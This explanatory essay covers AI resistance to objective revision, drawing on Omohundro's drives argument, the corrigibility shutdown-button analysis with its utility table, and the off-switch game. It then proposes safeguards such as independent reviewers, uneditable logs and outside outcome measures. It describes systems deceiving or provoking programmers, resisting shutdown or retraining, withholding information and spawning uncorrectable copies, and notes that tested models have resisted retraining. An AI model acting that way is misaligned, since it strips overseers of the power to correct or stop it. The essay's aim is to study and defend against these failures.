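The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable systems would acquire an interest in how their objectives are revised. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that a system will almost always do best by its present objective if it keeps pursuing it. His example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such a robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

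The argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance its present objective.
2. It can predict that a revision would change its later behavior.
3. By its present objective, that later behavior would be worse.
4. It has some way to make the revision less likely, at a cost smaller than the expected loss.

If all four hold, the system will act to prevent the revision, even without a fear of death or any attachment to its identity. Understanding what its designers wanted doesn't prevent this, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility*. A system can correctly conclude that its designers meant to give it a different objective and still rate the correction poorly, because it rates everything by its current objective. Its best strategy may then be to deceive the designers about that objective.

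Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A system might change its objective if the objective refers to its own contents, if storing it takes too much memory, or if adding a commitment to retaliate, even to its own detriment, would deter an enemy. It might also accept a change if it would otherwise be destroyed.

The first premise is the most doubtful for current AI. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, disputes that AI systems are goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means. Soares and colleagues limit their own claim to agents that maximise expected utility. Training selects weights that produced high-scoring outputs, but the resulting model doesn't necessarily represent the score as its goal or plan to protect it. A language model may behave more like a large collection of habits that vary with the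 prompt. Many recommenders predict only the next click and have no mechanism for planning around next month's review.

The objection is much stronger against deliberate resistance than against influence in general. Bob's recommender can have influence without a plan to protect its objective, because training can reinforce whatever earns more clicks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" when it scores well on a stated reward that differs from what people want, and "strongly strategic" when it might rewrite its reward or manipulate people to keep it.

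In tests, some language models have acted to prevent developers from retraining them or shutting them down. But behavior varies greatly between models and situations, so these results don't show which side is right.

The risk of resistance seems likely to grow as developers train systems to plan over longer periods and give them more ways to act. A spam filter with a bad objective only needs a new one, but an agent that can edit files, write messages and start other agents also needs people to check what it does when it learns that a revision is coming.

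### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections. At a minimum, it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate the people making them. It must also repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it creates. A system that accepted its own shutdown after starting an uncorrectable copy of itself would not be corrigible.

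The simplest correction is a button that shuts the system down. If the system gets its normal utility when nobody presses the button and a separate utility for shutting down when somebody does, it will prefer one of these outcomes unless the two utilities match.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. For a cost of 1 point on the task, the system can reduce that chance to 10% by misleading them, or raise it to 90% by provoking them. These are its expected utilities:

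| Utility of shutting down | Carry on normally | Mislead the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth too little, the system does best by preventing it, and if shutdown is worth too much, by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the system gains nothing by changing the chance of a button press, so it carries on normally.

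This indifference is fragile because it requires designers to know how much utility is available without a shutdown, and it gives the system no reason to repair a broken button. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had no design that met all their requirements, even for this small problem. A real revision is harder because the system has to keep working afterwards with a different objective.

They also reject adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. A system with a reason to mislead people would then search for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They compare adding the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

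### A robot with a reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a system with an incentive to keep its off switch. The robot in the paper's model tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6 if she knows which case is true and allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could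 either help or do harm.

The result changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. The robot in this example should then wait only if that probability is below 40%, its own estimated chance of being wrong. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. Once it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

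People would sometimes want a system to keep a user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a system that has become confident for bad reasons would also keep its reviewers from switching it off.

Soares and colleagues raise a related objection. A system that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and is uncertain only about how to do it, might carefully investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them, because it isn't uncertain about whether its designers chose the right objective. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about the real goal. For a review, the system has to be uncertain about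 the objective itself, including the method by which it learned that objective.

### Safeguards for the revision process

Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no incentive to resist revision than restrain one that does. Until developers can reliably build such a system, they can at least protect the evidence, people and authority that a revision depends on.

One protection is to use raters and reviewers whom the system can't influence. The company could decide before launch how to select them, draw them at random from people who haven't used the system, and have staff choose the material they see. This prevents the system from picking the reviewers most likely to approve. It also excludes the people with the most relevant experience, since someone who has never used a video service can't say from experience whether people regret the time they spend on it. Users could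 give evidence to a panel of non-users, but the panel would then have to judge whether the system had shaped their testimony. If nearly everyone uses the service, there may be few suitable reviewers.

A shorter horizon reduces the reward for changing people. Converting Bob is no longer worthwhile if the system plans only one or two steps ahead, and some kinds of influence take so many steps that a short-horizon system can't learn them. But the system also can't plan for benefits that take time, such as teaching a difficult subject. A short horizon can also make some harms worse. Clickbait raises engagement now and destroys trust later, and a short-horizon system doesn't account for the later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really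 short.

Developers can also record what people want before they use the system, then ask them again later. A comparison group without the system shows how much would have changed anyway. Suppose 70% of new users say accuracy matters to them. A year later, the figure is 50% among users and 65% in the comparison group. If the groups were alike at the start, the system probably accounts for 15 points of the 20-point drop. Developers should find out why it had this effect before they treat users' current opinions as support for the objective.

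The comparison group has to go without the service for a year. People who come to care less about accuracy may have good reasons, and treating the first survey as binding would recreate reward lock-in, so a company should use it to raise questions and not to overrule people. The first survey isn't a neutral measurement either. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that framing affects the preferences people express. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Using the same wording for both groups and both surveys makes the comparison fairer, though the first survey may still have influenced people.

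The authority to revise an objective shouldn't depend on the system's own reports. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a robot that predicts its reward will be rewritten might withhold information to preserve the original. Reviewers therefore need logs that the system can't edit, and measures of results from a source other than the system. A hospital can use patients' medical records, and an electricity company can count real outages instead of using a simulator that its agent can modify. Engineers also need to be able to replace the objective without the system's help, and to find any copies or other agents the system has started.

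This independence slows the review and limits the information available to it. A model can summarise a million conversations, while a review team might read a few thousand, and the model may detect a problem that nobody else has noticed. The team can use the model's summary for leads and check a random sample of the original conversations. That would catch many false claims in the summary, but might miss a rare problem that the summary left out.

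Reviewers who can overrule a system will sometimes overrule it when it is right. In the off-switch example, a person who errs 10% of the time reduces the value of waiting from 6 to 5. Waiting is still much better than acting at once, which has a value of 2, so the robot should leave the switch connected.
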